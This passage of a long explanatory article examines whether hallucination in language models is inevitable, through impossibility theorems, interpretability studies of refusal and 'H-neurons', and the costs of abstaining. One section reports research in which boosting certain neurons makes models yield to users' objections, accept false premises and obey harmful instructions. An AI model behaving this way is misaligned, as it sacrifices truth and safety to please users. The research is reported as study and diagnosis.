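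LeCun's percentage is the chance that an answer contains no error anywhere, while Miranda's is the chance that the model is on track at the end. If the errors occur in working that the user never reads, only the end matters. But in a letter or a legal brief, a false sentence in the second paragraph is still an error even if the conclusion is sound, unless the model goes back and corrects it.

Models also recover more easily from reasoning errors than from missing facts. Self-consistency is a technique that samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues report that it raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but that it does not help when the model lacks the relevant fact, because then every sample fails. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, so voting could not have produced the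 right one, although the disagreement between them would have been a good reason to abstain.

#### Is writing one token at a time to blame?

Even if errors compound, producing text one token at a time may not cause them. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as a series of next-token probabilities, so Kalai and colleagues consider the next-token view of language models no more significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time. They trace errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, and their analysis would apply equally to a model that produced a whole page at once.

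LeCun favours a different design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which learns to predict abstract representations instead of every detail of its input. Kalai and colleagues' result for base models does not directly cover this design. But a question-answering system built on it would still need some way to respond when asked for a birthday it had never learned.

### What "inherent" can mean

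People who claim that hallucination is inherent often don't distinguish what is true of today's models from what must be true of any model. In Fortune (2023), Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, said she didn't think any model of the time was free of hallucination. Her statement was about existing models and doesn't rule out a complete fix later. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) describes hallucination as a "foundational feature" of generative AI, but also reports that AI companies could do more to limit it. A guide from the Illinois Tech library calls hallucinations inevitable but says they may become less frequent.

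The claim is most convincing for base models. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a base model that fits its training text well will make errors about facts it has no way to learn. There are trivial exceptions, such as a model that only outputs "I don't know" or one that copies random documents from error-free training text, but neither is a good model of language. Karpathy's remark and the legal-brief argument also concern what a model learns from predicting text, so they apply most directly to base models.

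The claim could instead mean that every model trained from a base model must hallucinate. As stated, this is false, because a model trained to decline every question makes no errors, so the claim has to be limited to models that remain useful. The informal arguments don't establish this narrower claim, because they describe what pretraining rewards, and post-training can reward something else. The experiments haven't refuted it either, since even the models trained to abstain gave many wrong answers.

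A system with a narrow enough range, such as a calculator, can answer questions without hallucinating, so the broadest claim, that any system that answers questions must hallucinate, is wrong. Scientific American reports a proof that every language model will hallucinate about some part of the world. It also quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who accepts that the proof seems accurate but considers it too broad to explain much about why particular falsehoods occur. He points out that models also fail on simple requests.

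Arbuzov and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that if an unlimited range of tasks keeps producing failures that need different fixes, no finite set of fixes can cover them all. In a bounded use, such as reviewing one kind of contract, they expect the same failures to recur, so a finite set might be enough. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because it comes largely from published lists of 8 to 20 error categories, and researchers chose how broad to make each category. A single category such as "factual error" could contain thousands of failures that each need a separate fix.

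## What do the impossibility proofs establish?

Each theorem about hallucination depends on its definitions of a model, the truth and an error. Some establish a minimum error rate for base models. Others prove only that a false answer must exist, perhaps to a question nobody will ever ask. Nearly all of them still allow a model to avoid hallucinating, most commonly by abstaining.

### Facts that appear only once

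Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive a minimum hallucination rate from the facts that appear just once in the training text. They make the model's task easy by assuming that the training text contains no falsehoods, each document states at most one fact, and the world never changes. But the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the text helps a model work them out. One of their examples is what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Sums are not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic.

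Suppose 1,000 documents each give one person's birthday. A hundred famous people appear in eight documents each, and 200 obscure people appear in one each. A document picked at random has a 20% chance of giving a birthday that appears in none of the other 999. So the next document from the same source also has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday the model has never seen. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

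If 20% of new documents give unseen birthdays, about 20% of the birthdays a calibrated base model generates must also be unseen. The model has no information about these, so it gets only one in 365 right, and just under 20% of all the birthdays it generates are false. This rate depends on the share of documents rather than the share of people. Two thirds of the people in this example appear only once, but they account for only a fifth of the documents.

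The formal version subtracts several terms from this estimate. With at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents and M is the share of them whose fact appears in no other document. The bound also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If some people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn their habits and may hallucinate less.

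The formula guarantees nothing in the birthday example, so the 20% is an expectation. With 1,000 documents, the last term alone is 22%. The third term is even larger, at 300/364, or 82%, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The formula works better for lunches or citations, where the ratio of false statements to true ones is far higher.

Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody could prove a much higher minimum without further assumptions. They describe a model that memorises every fact in its training text and guesses at random among unseen statements just often enough to stay calibrated. Its hallucination rate is no higher than M.

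The theorem does not explain invented references. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes, so few references appear only once. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references are not statistically necessary, and suggest that limited model capacity may be a cause.

#### What "calibrated" means here

In Kalai and Vempala's theorem, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with that same probability in real text. This differs from calibration in the sense of stated confidence matching accuracy. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question about an obscure birthday is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because ordinary documents give the date, but its stated confidence could still be perfectly accurate. So the theorem does not imply that a model with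 accurate confidence must hallucinate.

The result does not apply to a model that gives up this kind of calibration. Kalai and Vempala note that post-training already reduces hallucination while making models less calibrated, and they write that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

*Innovation* (2026) gives a related bound that does not depend on calibration. It assumes that few statements outside the training data are true, and that all of them are equally likely to be true. Any model then hallucinates at a rate roughly proportional to how often it makes such statements. For example, if 5% of a model's output consists of birthdays that were not in its training data, nearly all of them will be false, however the developer trained it. A model can avoid these hallucinations by repeating only what it has seen or by declining to answer.

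### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues extended the earlier result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They start from the idea that generating a valid answer is at least as hard as recognising one. For example, a model that cannot distinguish correct birthdays from incorrect ones cannot reliably produce correct ones.

They turn the language model into a judge of validity. The test set is half valid responses from the training distribution and half random errors. The judge accepts a response if the model gives it a high enough probability. For a single prompt, the theorem is

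err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols mean:

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test set that the judge gets wrong. The letters stand for "Is-It-Valid".
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses. The judge accepts a response if its probability is above 1/|E|. With several prompts, the formula uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E|.
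- δ is the miscalibration: the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses the judge accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

Suppose the model has never seen a person's birthday, and the training distribution always gives a date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A model that guesses evenly gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is right about the errors and wrong about the true date, so err_iiv is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

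A model that always answers "I don't know" has the same err_iiv, because the judge still rejects the true date. But the judge now accepts "I don't know". The model gives that answer a probability of 1 and the training distribution gives it 0, so δ is 1. The bound drops below zero, which is consistent with the model's actual error rate of zero.

#### Why the bound holds

The proof counts the judge's two kinds of mistake separately, starting with accepted falsehoods. The judge accepts a falsehood only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, while each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test set. So each accepted falsehood adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

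The judge may also reject valid responses. If these make up a share r of the training distribution, they add r/2 to err_iiv. A calibrated model gives all the responses that the judge rejects a total probability within δ of r. Valid responses can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least r − |V|/|E| − δ, must go to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

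Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose the accepted responses make up 80% of the training distribution but the model gives them only 70%. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the training loss, so a training procedure that can make this adjustment will tend to make it. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to that factor. They also cite OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

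The proof uses only the probabilities of complete responses, so the bound does not depend on next-word prediction or on the transformer design.

#### How large the guaranteed rate is

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum from the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of N training examples that answer a prompt no other example answers. With at least 99% probability,

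err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

This replaces the 82-point deduction for birthdays with 2/364, or about half a point. A strong guarantee still requires a lot of data. If sr is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed error rate is at least 7.7% with a million examples and at least 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm whose error rate on 100 million examples would be at most about 20.1%, so the 18% bound can't be raised much.

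Real training text contains errors, and people ask questions that differ from those in it. Kalai and colleagues expect both to raise error rates. But Kalai and Vempala say real-world conditions could also lower error rates, for instance if a model learns better from documents that contain several related facts.

The theorem applies to poor models as well as missing facts. A trigram model, an old design, predicts each word from the previous two. It must continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because both end in "out of". If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong at least half the time. This bound does not apply to a model that uses more of the sentence.

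Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models".

### Too little memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study the case where a model lacks room for all the facts it has read. The model must recognise which claims are facts, when facts are rare among plausible claims and have no pattern. Its training data are perfect and include every fact.

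The problem resembles the one a Bloom filter faces. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure that records which items belong to a set. The standard version recognises every item it has stored, but it also accepts some items it never stored. Guo and Li prove that the memory needed per fact depends on the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the scores given to facts and those given to non-facts. A filter that accepts every fact and a share f of non-facts needs log₂(1/f) bits per fact.

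Suppose there are a million real citations among a quadrillion plausible ones, and the filter has 10 bits for each real citation. If it accepts every real one, it must also accept about one in every 1,024 false ones, or nearly a trillion. If it declines more often and accepts only half the real ones, under the same rule it can accept as few as one in 4.2 million false ones, which is still about 240 million.

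Guo and Li conclude that the best use of limited memory is to give some non-facts high confidence, rather than to abstain or forget. They find that hallucinations persist for this reason in experiments on synthetic and real data. This could explain invented references, which the theorem about once-seen facts leaves open. But "best" depends on how serious each mistake is, and a developer who minds false citations far more than missing ones could choose a different balance. More memory would also help, as would looking up each citation in a database.

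### A truth built to contradict every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. They treat a model as a program that gives one answer to each possible question. They define the truth as a function that assigns each question its single correct answer, and they count any other answer as a hallucination.

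The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. If we list all the models and all the questions in order, we can choose the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second on the second, and so on. The table shows this for four models and yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
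|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | yes | no | yes |

The correct answer is the opposite of each answer in bold, so every model makes at least one mistake. Model 4 makes only one. The same argument works for an endless list. Xu and colleagues include every stage of each model's training in the list, so further training only leads to another model on the list, which also makes at least one mistake.

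To show that each listed model makes infinitely many errors, the proof defines the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point. The first model is then wrong about every question, and the hundredth is wrong about every question from the hundredth on. The proof is valid, but it describes a world very unlike ours, where models answer a great many questions correctly.

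The theorem fixes the models first and then constructs a truth that each of them gets wrong on some question. It shows that no single model, however much training it receives, can succeed for every truth that a program could compute. It does not show that any particular truth is beyond all models, because the constructed truth is computable. A program can run each model on the question chosen for it and give a different answer, and that program would answer every question correctly.

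Xu and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion about real models by treating their formal world as part of the real one. Some real problems do fit that formal world, such as listing every string of length n from a two-letter alphabet. This takes at least 2^n steps, which is more than a trillion for n = 40. Every current model works within a time limit that grows far more slowly than 2^n, so for large enough n it cannot finish the list, though it can truthfully reply that the list is too long.

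*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the diagonal argument to claim that no present architecture or increase in scale can overcome hallucination. It calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional" because the errors are infinite. Subbarao Kambhampati objects that the proof is too broad to explain ordinary failures, and he seems to be right. When a model gives the wrong date for Adam Kalai's birthday, the error doesn't arise from a truth chosen to contradict the model, and a small table could store the correct date. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not account for errors on problems within a model's abilities.

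The theorem covers only models that learn about the truth solely from training examples, so it does not apply to one that consults a search engine or database. A model can also avoid hallucinating by never answering. The paper's discussion treats refusals as safe, although its definition counts "I don't know" as an error unless that happens to be the correct answer. However many questions a model refuses, the argument applies only once it answers one outside its training data.

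### Questions that no program can settle

Diagonalisation is also used in proofs about the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. In 2024 Banerjee and colleagues used his result and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that hallucination is an inherent feature of language models. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), they reduce the task of a model detecting its own hallucinations to the halting problem and conclude that the model cannot remove them by itself.

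*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) proves that a model which tries to answer every halting question must be wrong on infinitely many. It says that the model must "guess or refuse" and that hallucination inevitably follows. Guessing does lead to hallucination, but a refusal makes no false claim. A model can also avoid false claims on questions that mathematics leaves open. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, as an example. Under the standard axioms, neither "yes" nor "no" is a correct answer, but a model can correctly say that the axioms neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis.

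A model can avoid errors by abstaining, which leaves the question of how much it can still answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) frames the problem this way, using known results from the theory of computation. A standard construction shows why a model that never errs must leave some questions unanswered.

Suppose a system always replies to questions about programs with "0", "1" or "I don't know". Suppose also that a program P queries the system about P's own output, then outputs 1 if the reply is "0" and 0 if it is anything else. Both "0" and "1" are therefore wrong, so a system that is never wrong must reply "I don't know". P then outputs 0, so the question had a definite answer that the system could not give.

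A developer could patch the system by storing the answer for P, but someone could then write a new program that consults the patched system in the same way. Patching can continue forever without covering every such question. Still, each patched system leaves a question unanswered rather than answering it falsely, and few users are likely to ask about a program written to defeat the system they are using.

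### How infinitely many errors can be rare

Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal theorem and prove a stronger version, in which every computable model gets infinitely many questions wrong when judged against the same fixed ground truth. They deny that this shows how often a model will be wrong in use.

Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others makes infinitely many errors. But people ask one of those other questions only about once in a million times (1 in 2^20). So infinitely many errors can have an arbitrarily small total probability.

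Suzuki and colleagues then prove that, for any truth and any fixed distribution of questions, enough training data can bring the probability of error as close to zero as desired. They assume that every training answer is acceptable and that training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions. They do not require the truth to be computable or make any assumptions about grammar.

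The proof uses a program that stores the answer to each question in its training data and returns an empty string for any other question. Very long questions are rare, so the training data only need to cover nearly all the short ones. Suzuki and colleagues count the empty string as an error if it is not an acceptable answer. But an empty string contains no false claim, so the program never hallucinates if hallucination is defined as a plausible falsehood.

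The program needs an impractical amount of data. If questions use only 26 letters and a space, and just over 99% of them have at most 20 characters, Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires about 10^34 training examples for 98% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. They show that no method could do much better in the worst case without further assumptions about language. They present the program only to show that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm rather than the limit proved by the diagonal argument.

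This is a good reply to the diagonal argument, but it does not refute the bound for facts that appear once. Kalai and Vempala, who proved that bound, assume that the training data and the real world share the same distribution, though Suzuki and colleagues set it aside as a result about training data that differ from the real world. The two results agree when data are unlimited, because the chance of meeting a fact for the first time then falls towards zero. With limited data, that chance may stay substantial. Kalai and Vempala note that in many datasets a constant share of the distinct items appears only once, however large the dataset grows. Their bound depends on the share of documents containing such items, which can still fall, though perhaps slowly.

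### Validity against breadth

Another group of theorems concerns models that must produce new text without knowing the rules that make it valid. In the basic setting, an opponent picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known list. The opponent then reveals the language's strings one by one, so that every string eventually appears. A generator must use these examples to produce valid strings it has not yet seen.

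Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any list of languages that can be numbered one, two, three and so on, a generator can stop making errors after some finite time. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes this result as surprising because Dana Angluin had obtained strong impossibility results in the 1980s for the harder task of identifying which language the opponent chose.

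The generator can succeed by sticking to safe outputs. Suppose the possible languages are "all whole numbers from −1 up", "all whole numbers from −2 up" and so on, together with "all whole numbers". A generator that always outputs a number larger than any it has seen is never wrong, but it never produces most of the negative numbers, even when they are valid.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies this tension between validity and breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid strings. For broad classes of languages, a generator that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or miss part of the valid range, which is called mode collapse.

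The whole-number example shows why. The opponent reveals numbers from −1 up until the generator's range is exactly those numbers. The opponent then reveals −2, waits for the range to extend to −2, reveals −3, and so on. If the generator ever stops extending its range, it fails on the language the opponent is then revealing. If it always extends its range, the opponent eventually reveals every whole number, and the generator's range has repeatedly been too narrow. The generator could avoid this by covering all whole numbers early on, but it would then produce invalid numbers if the language started at, say, −5.

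Two papers from 2026 study generators that may keep making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* allows infinitely many errors but limits their rate. It proves that a higher limit allows success on some collections of languages that are impossible under a lower one. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* adds deadlines for producing strings. However generous the deadlines, there are collections for which a generator that keeps its hallucination rate within a set limit covers only a negligible share of the language in time.

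These results apply to chatbots only loosely. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator may choose any safe string, but a user who asks for Kalai's birthday wants that particular fact. Their theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a chatbot to answer such questions correctly. A useful assistant also does not need to be able to produce every valid sentence, so it can avoid the trade-off with breadth by keeping to a narrower range, provided that range still includes what its users need.

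### What each theorem rules out

None of these theorems rules out catalogue elimination. The table shows which other senses each theorem affects.

| Result | What it rules out | Sense of "eliminate" affected | Does abstaining escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | A calibrated base model that avoids errors on facts seen once | Strict; also practical, if such facts are common | Yes, by giving up calibration |
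| Kalai and colleagues | A calibrated base model that avoids errors where it cannot recognise valid answers | Strict; also practical, if such questions are common | Yes, by giving up calibration |
| *Innovation* | Stating unseen arbitrary facts without error | Strict; also practical, if the model does so often | Yes |
| Guo and Li | Recognising every fact and no falsehood with too little memory | Strict, and elimination of confident error | Fully only if it declines enough; otherwise errors become rarer |
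| Xu and colleagues | One model that is right for every computable truth | Strict | Yes, if it answers nothing outside its training data |
| Halting-problem results | A program that answers every such question correctly | Strict | Yes, but some questions with definite answers go unanswered |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Full breadth without invalid output, for many collections of languages | Strict | Yes, by producing a narrower range |

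## Can a model tell what it does not know?

Training a model to decline questions works only if something inside it differs between the questions it would get right and those it would get wrong. Researchers have found several internal signals of the kind Karpathy assumed, but they all flag some right answers and miss some wrong ones.

### A default tendency to decline

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, declines to answer a question. The researchers looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they raise or lower one another's activity. They were surprised to find that the model declines by default. Some features lead the model to reply that it has too little information, and these stay active unless other features suppress them. When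 the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this default, so the model answers. The name Michael Batkin does not activate those features strongly enough, so the model declines to name his sport.

The model declines to answer by default when it acts as an assistant, but not when it simply continues text. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continues with "Pickleball". In a conversation, the same model's reply is an apology that it can't find a record of him.

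To test whether the known-entity features cause the behaviour, the researchers activated them artificially while asking about Batkin. The model quite consistently answered that he plays chess. When they suppressed the same kind of feature in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave a reply such as "Underspecified" instead of naming basketball. But activating the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the successful interventions needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The features therefore explain only part of the behaviour. Anthropic also acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work.

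An earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), used sparse autoencoders to find related signals. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activity down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Some patterns indicated whether the model recognised an entity such as an athlete or a film. By strengthening or weakening these patterns, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about entities it didn't. They trained the autoencoders on a base model, but the patterns also controlled refusals in the chat model built from it. This suggests that pretraining produced the signal and post-training connected it to refusing, much as Karpathy supposed.

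According to Anthropic, the suppression can happen by mistake when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that other people wrote. Some of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

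So this signal reflects how familiar a name is, and a model can recognise a name without having the fact the user wants. That may be what went wrong with Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT gave the right university and was only a year out on the date, so it probably had some information about him, but it did not have the title. This is a guess, because nobody has traced that answer. If a developer made the default harder to suppress, the model would invent fewer papers for people whose names it half recognises, but it would also decline questions about moderately familiar people that it could have answered correctly.

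### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the signal in individual neurons, the small computing units inside a network. They asked six models general-knowledge quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset, putting each question to each model ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without ever declining to answer. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the words containing the answer. They then trained a classifier to recognise hallucinations from these contributions, with a penalty that set the weights of nearly all neurons to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, called "H-neurons", made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

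The researchers tested the classifier on one answer per question. Each test set contained equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful responses, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the percentage of responses that the classifier judged correctly, with the result for the same number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets.

| Model | TriviaQA | Web questions (NQ-Open) | Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | Questions about invented things |
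|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

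A classifier trained only on quiz questions worked fairly well on biomedical questions and usually very well on questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". But for Llama 3.1 8B, it did worse on questions about invented things than a classifier that used random neurons. For most models, it misjudged about three in ten answers to web questions.

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher activity generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading text, give up a right answer when the user objected, and obey harmful instructions. One exception was Gemma 3 4B, which gave in to the user's objections more often at first and then less often as the factor increased. The researchers conclude that these neurons produce "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense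 of truth or safety. None of the four tests counted wrong answers to ordinary factual questions, and the researchers accept that simply turning the neurons down is not enough to control hallucination.

The classifiers also worked better than chance on the six base models, and post-training had generally changed the H-neurons less than other neurons. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that hallucination originates in next-token prediction. But the result also supports patching, because it means a base model already contains some of the information a developer needs to teach it to abstain.

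#### An independent test

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. The classifier again predicted hallucinations. For Gemma, its AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. It used 4 to 10 of the model's 348,160 neurons.

Of the 22 neurons that the classifier selected across the three datasets, 19 had at least one close substitute, meaning an unselected neuron whose activity had a correlation above 0.7 with theirs. When the classifier was refitted on resampled data, it selected noticeably different neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three datasets. The signal seems to be spread over many neurons with similar activity, of which the classifier selects only a few. A developer therefore can't expect to find a small part of the network that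 causes hallucination and remove it.

Suppressing the selected neurons also brought no visible benefit. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues treat the drop as evidence that the selected neurons have a causal effect, but suppressing random neurons caused a drop more than half as large. They scored refusals as incorrect, so the figures don't show whether the model made more false statements or fewer. They also didn't check whether suppression had damaged the model's other abilities.

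In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) treats a pattern of activity that predicts whether a statement is true as a candidate for intervention, but notes that the prediction doesn't establish what changing the pattern will do. Abstention needs only the prediction, because a program could read the neurons as the model answers and replace a suspect answer with "I don't know" before the user sees it.

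A hallucination classifier has to work on questions unlike those it was trained on. The one that Cavus and colleagues trained on TriviaQA did so reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.87 on the biomedical questions in BioASQ and 0.72 on NQ-Open. The one trained on BioASQ had an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions but only 0.63 on TriviaQA, so it had probably learned something specific to the biomedical set. Its cut-off for calling an answer a hallucination transferred even less well. On TriviaQA, its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers averaged 50%, no better than chance.

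### How good are the signals?

Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values for signals that models or researchers use to judge factual answers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Most of the values lie between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies, which depend heavily on rare facts. Yona and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Farquhar and others, which found an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task.

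Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers disagree in meaning when it answers the same question several times. A program groups answers that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If a share p₁ of the answers falls into the first group, p₂ into the second and so on, the entropy is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Mistral 7B answered "Buffalo Sabres" all three times when Karpathy asked about Hašek's team, which makes one group and an entropy of zero. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which makes three equal groups and an entropy of log 3, about 1.1, the highest possible with three answers. Real tests generally use more samples. High entropy is a good reason to decline to answer, but low entropy is less informative, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also scores zero. As Huang points out, agreement among samples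 from one model is not independent evidence.

Models trained to abstain seem to fall within the same range. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B gave 68% fewer wrong answers and 16% fewer right ones with the three-way reward than when training pushed it to answer everything. If both versions would have been right on the same questions had they answered them all, treating an answer as high confidence and declining as low confidence gives an AUROC of about 0.76. This estimate is rough because the two versions were trained differently and may have differed in factual knowledge.

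#### Which errors the signals miss

An average AUROC can hide large differences between kinds of error. Kim and colleagues examined this when they re-tested the 14 published methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Confabulations (answers that were wrong under every variant and expressed no doubt) made up 36% of wrong answers. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell to 4%. Most of the other wrong answers then counted as expressed uncertainty, though a single "I don't know" was enough for that under their rule.

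Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the confabulations that remained after the invitation, compared with 34% of confabulations before it. They gave their highest hallucination scores to questions on which the model had expressed doubt in at least one variant, so they worked best where a simple instruction could already produce an admission of ignorance. Methods that read internal activity did better on confabulations than methods that rely on the model's words or compare its answers. However, results varied greatly among the seven detectors, and the tests covered only two fairly small models, so the findings may not hold for the largest ones.

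### What declining would cost

Yona and colleagues used 25,000 artificial answers in the simulation where a model lost 52% of its right answers. They drew each answer's confidence score from one of two overlapping distributions, one that leaned high for right answers and one that leaned low for wrong answers. They chose these distributions to resemble a published plot of how real models' confidence relates to their accuracy. They then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that poor calibration could not explain the result.

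The simulated model declines whenever its confidence is below a threshold, and the researchers looked for the threshold at which wrong answers fell to 5% of all questions. Their results work out as follows for 100 questions:

| AUROC | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Declined | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, if the model never declines | 75 | 25 | 0 | None |
| 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 52% |
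| 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 28% |
| 0.95 | Over 71 | 5 | Under 24 | Under 5% |

At an AUROC of 0.71, the model has to decline 39 questions it would have got right to avoid 20 errors. Few correct answers are lost only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95. Yona and colleagues say this is far above what any published method achieves on questions that depend on stored knowledge.

The 5% target is also less strict than it sounds, because it counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model still answers 41 questions and gets about 12% of them wrong. A user might reasonably want 95% of the given answers to be right. With the simulation's distributions, the model would then have to decline so often that it gave only about two right answers per 100 questions.

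The answers, confidence scores, error rate and losses of 52%, 28% and under 5% are all artificial. Only the AUROC values from earlier studies and the calibration plot that the simulation imitates were measured. No experiment has shown a real model losing 52% of its right answers in this way.

The share of right answers lost also depends on more than AUROC. The better of the two calibrated models in the earlier example had an AUROC of 0.81. It withheld only a quarter of its right answers, less than the simulated model loses at an AUROC of 0.85, even though it cut errors by more. It lost so few because most of its right answers had high confidence and most of its wrong ones had low confidence, with no gradual overlap between the two groups. Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the full curve of right answers against errors, because a single number can hide how many right answers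 are lost at the error rate a developer wants.

A developer also has to choose the threshold before knowing what users will ask. One method, conformal abstention, compares several sampled answers and uses example questions to set a threshold that keeps the risk of error below a limit. Huang notes that this control depends on the setting used for calibration. If users ask harder questions than the examples, errors may exceed the limit.

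### Is perfect separation out of reach?

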